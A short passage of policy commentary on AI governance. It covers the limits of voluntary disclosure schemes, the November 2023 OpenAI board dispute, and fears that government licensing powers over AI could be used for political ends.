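Published reports can be powerful, as Kelsey Piper's were in 2024, but they work by influencing customers, employees and politicians, and in November 2023 the employees sided with Sam Altman against the board. Turner, Scorah and Koch add that a company under a voluntary scheme can choose what to share and hide the rest. They saw the dismissal of Korbak and his colleagues, two days after the accord, as a warning to anyone who might help an evaluator too freely.

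Klein's pessimism has therefore held up better than Roose's or Cowen's confidence, but he imagined governments as cautious and struggling to restrain reckless companies. In 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on limits, while other officials were trying to get the company's most dangerous model into more government offices. Newton welcomed the administration's new interest in safety, but also reported the fear that it would use a licensing system to block models it considered "woke" or to extract favours. A government with the power to shut down AI systems, which OpenAI's directors lacked, could use it for reasons unrelated to safety.
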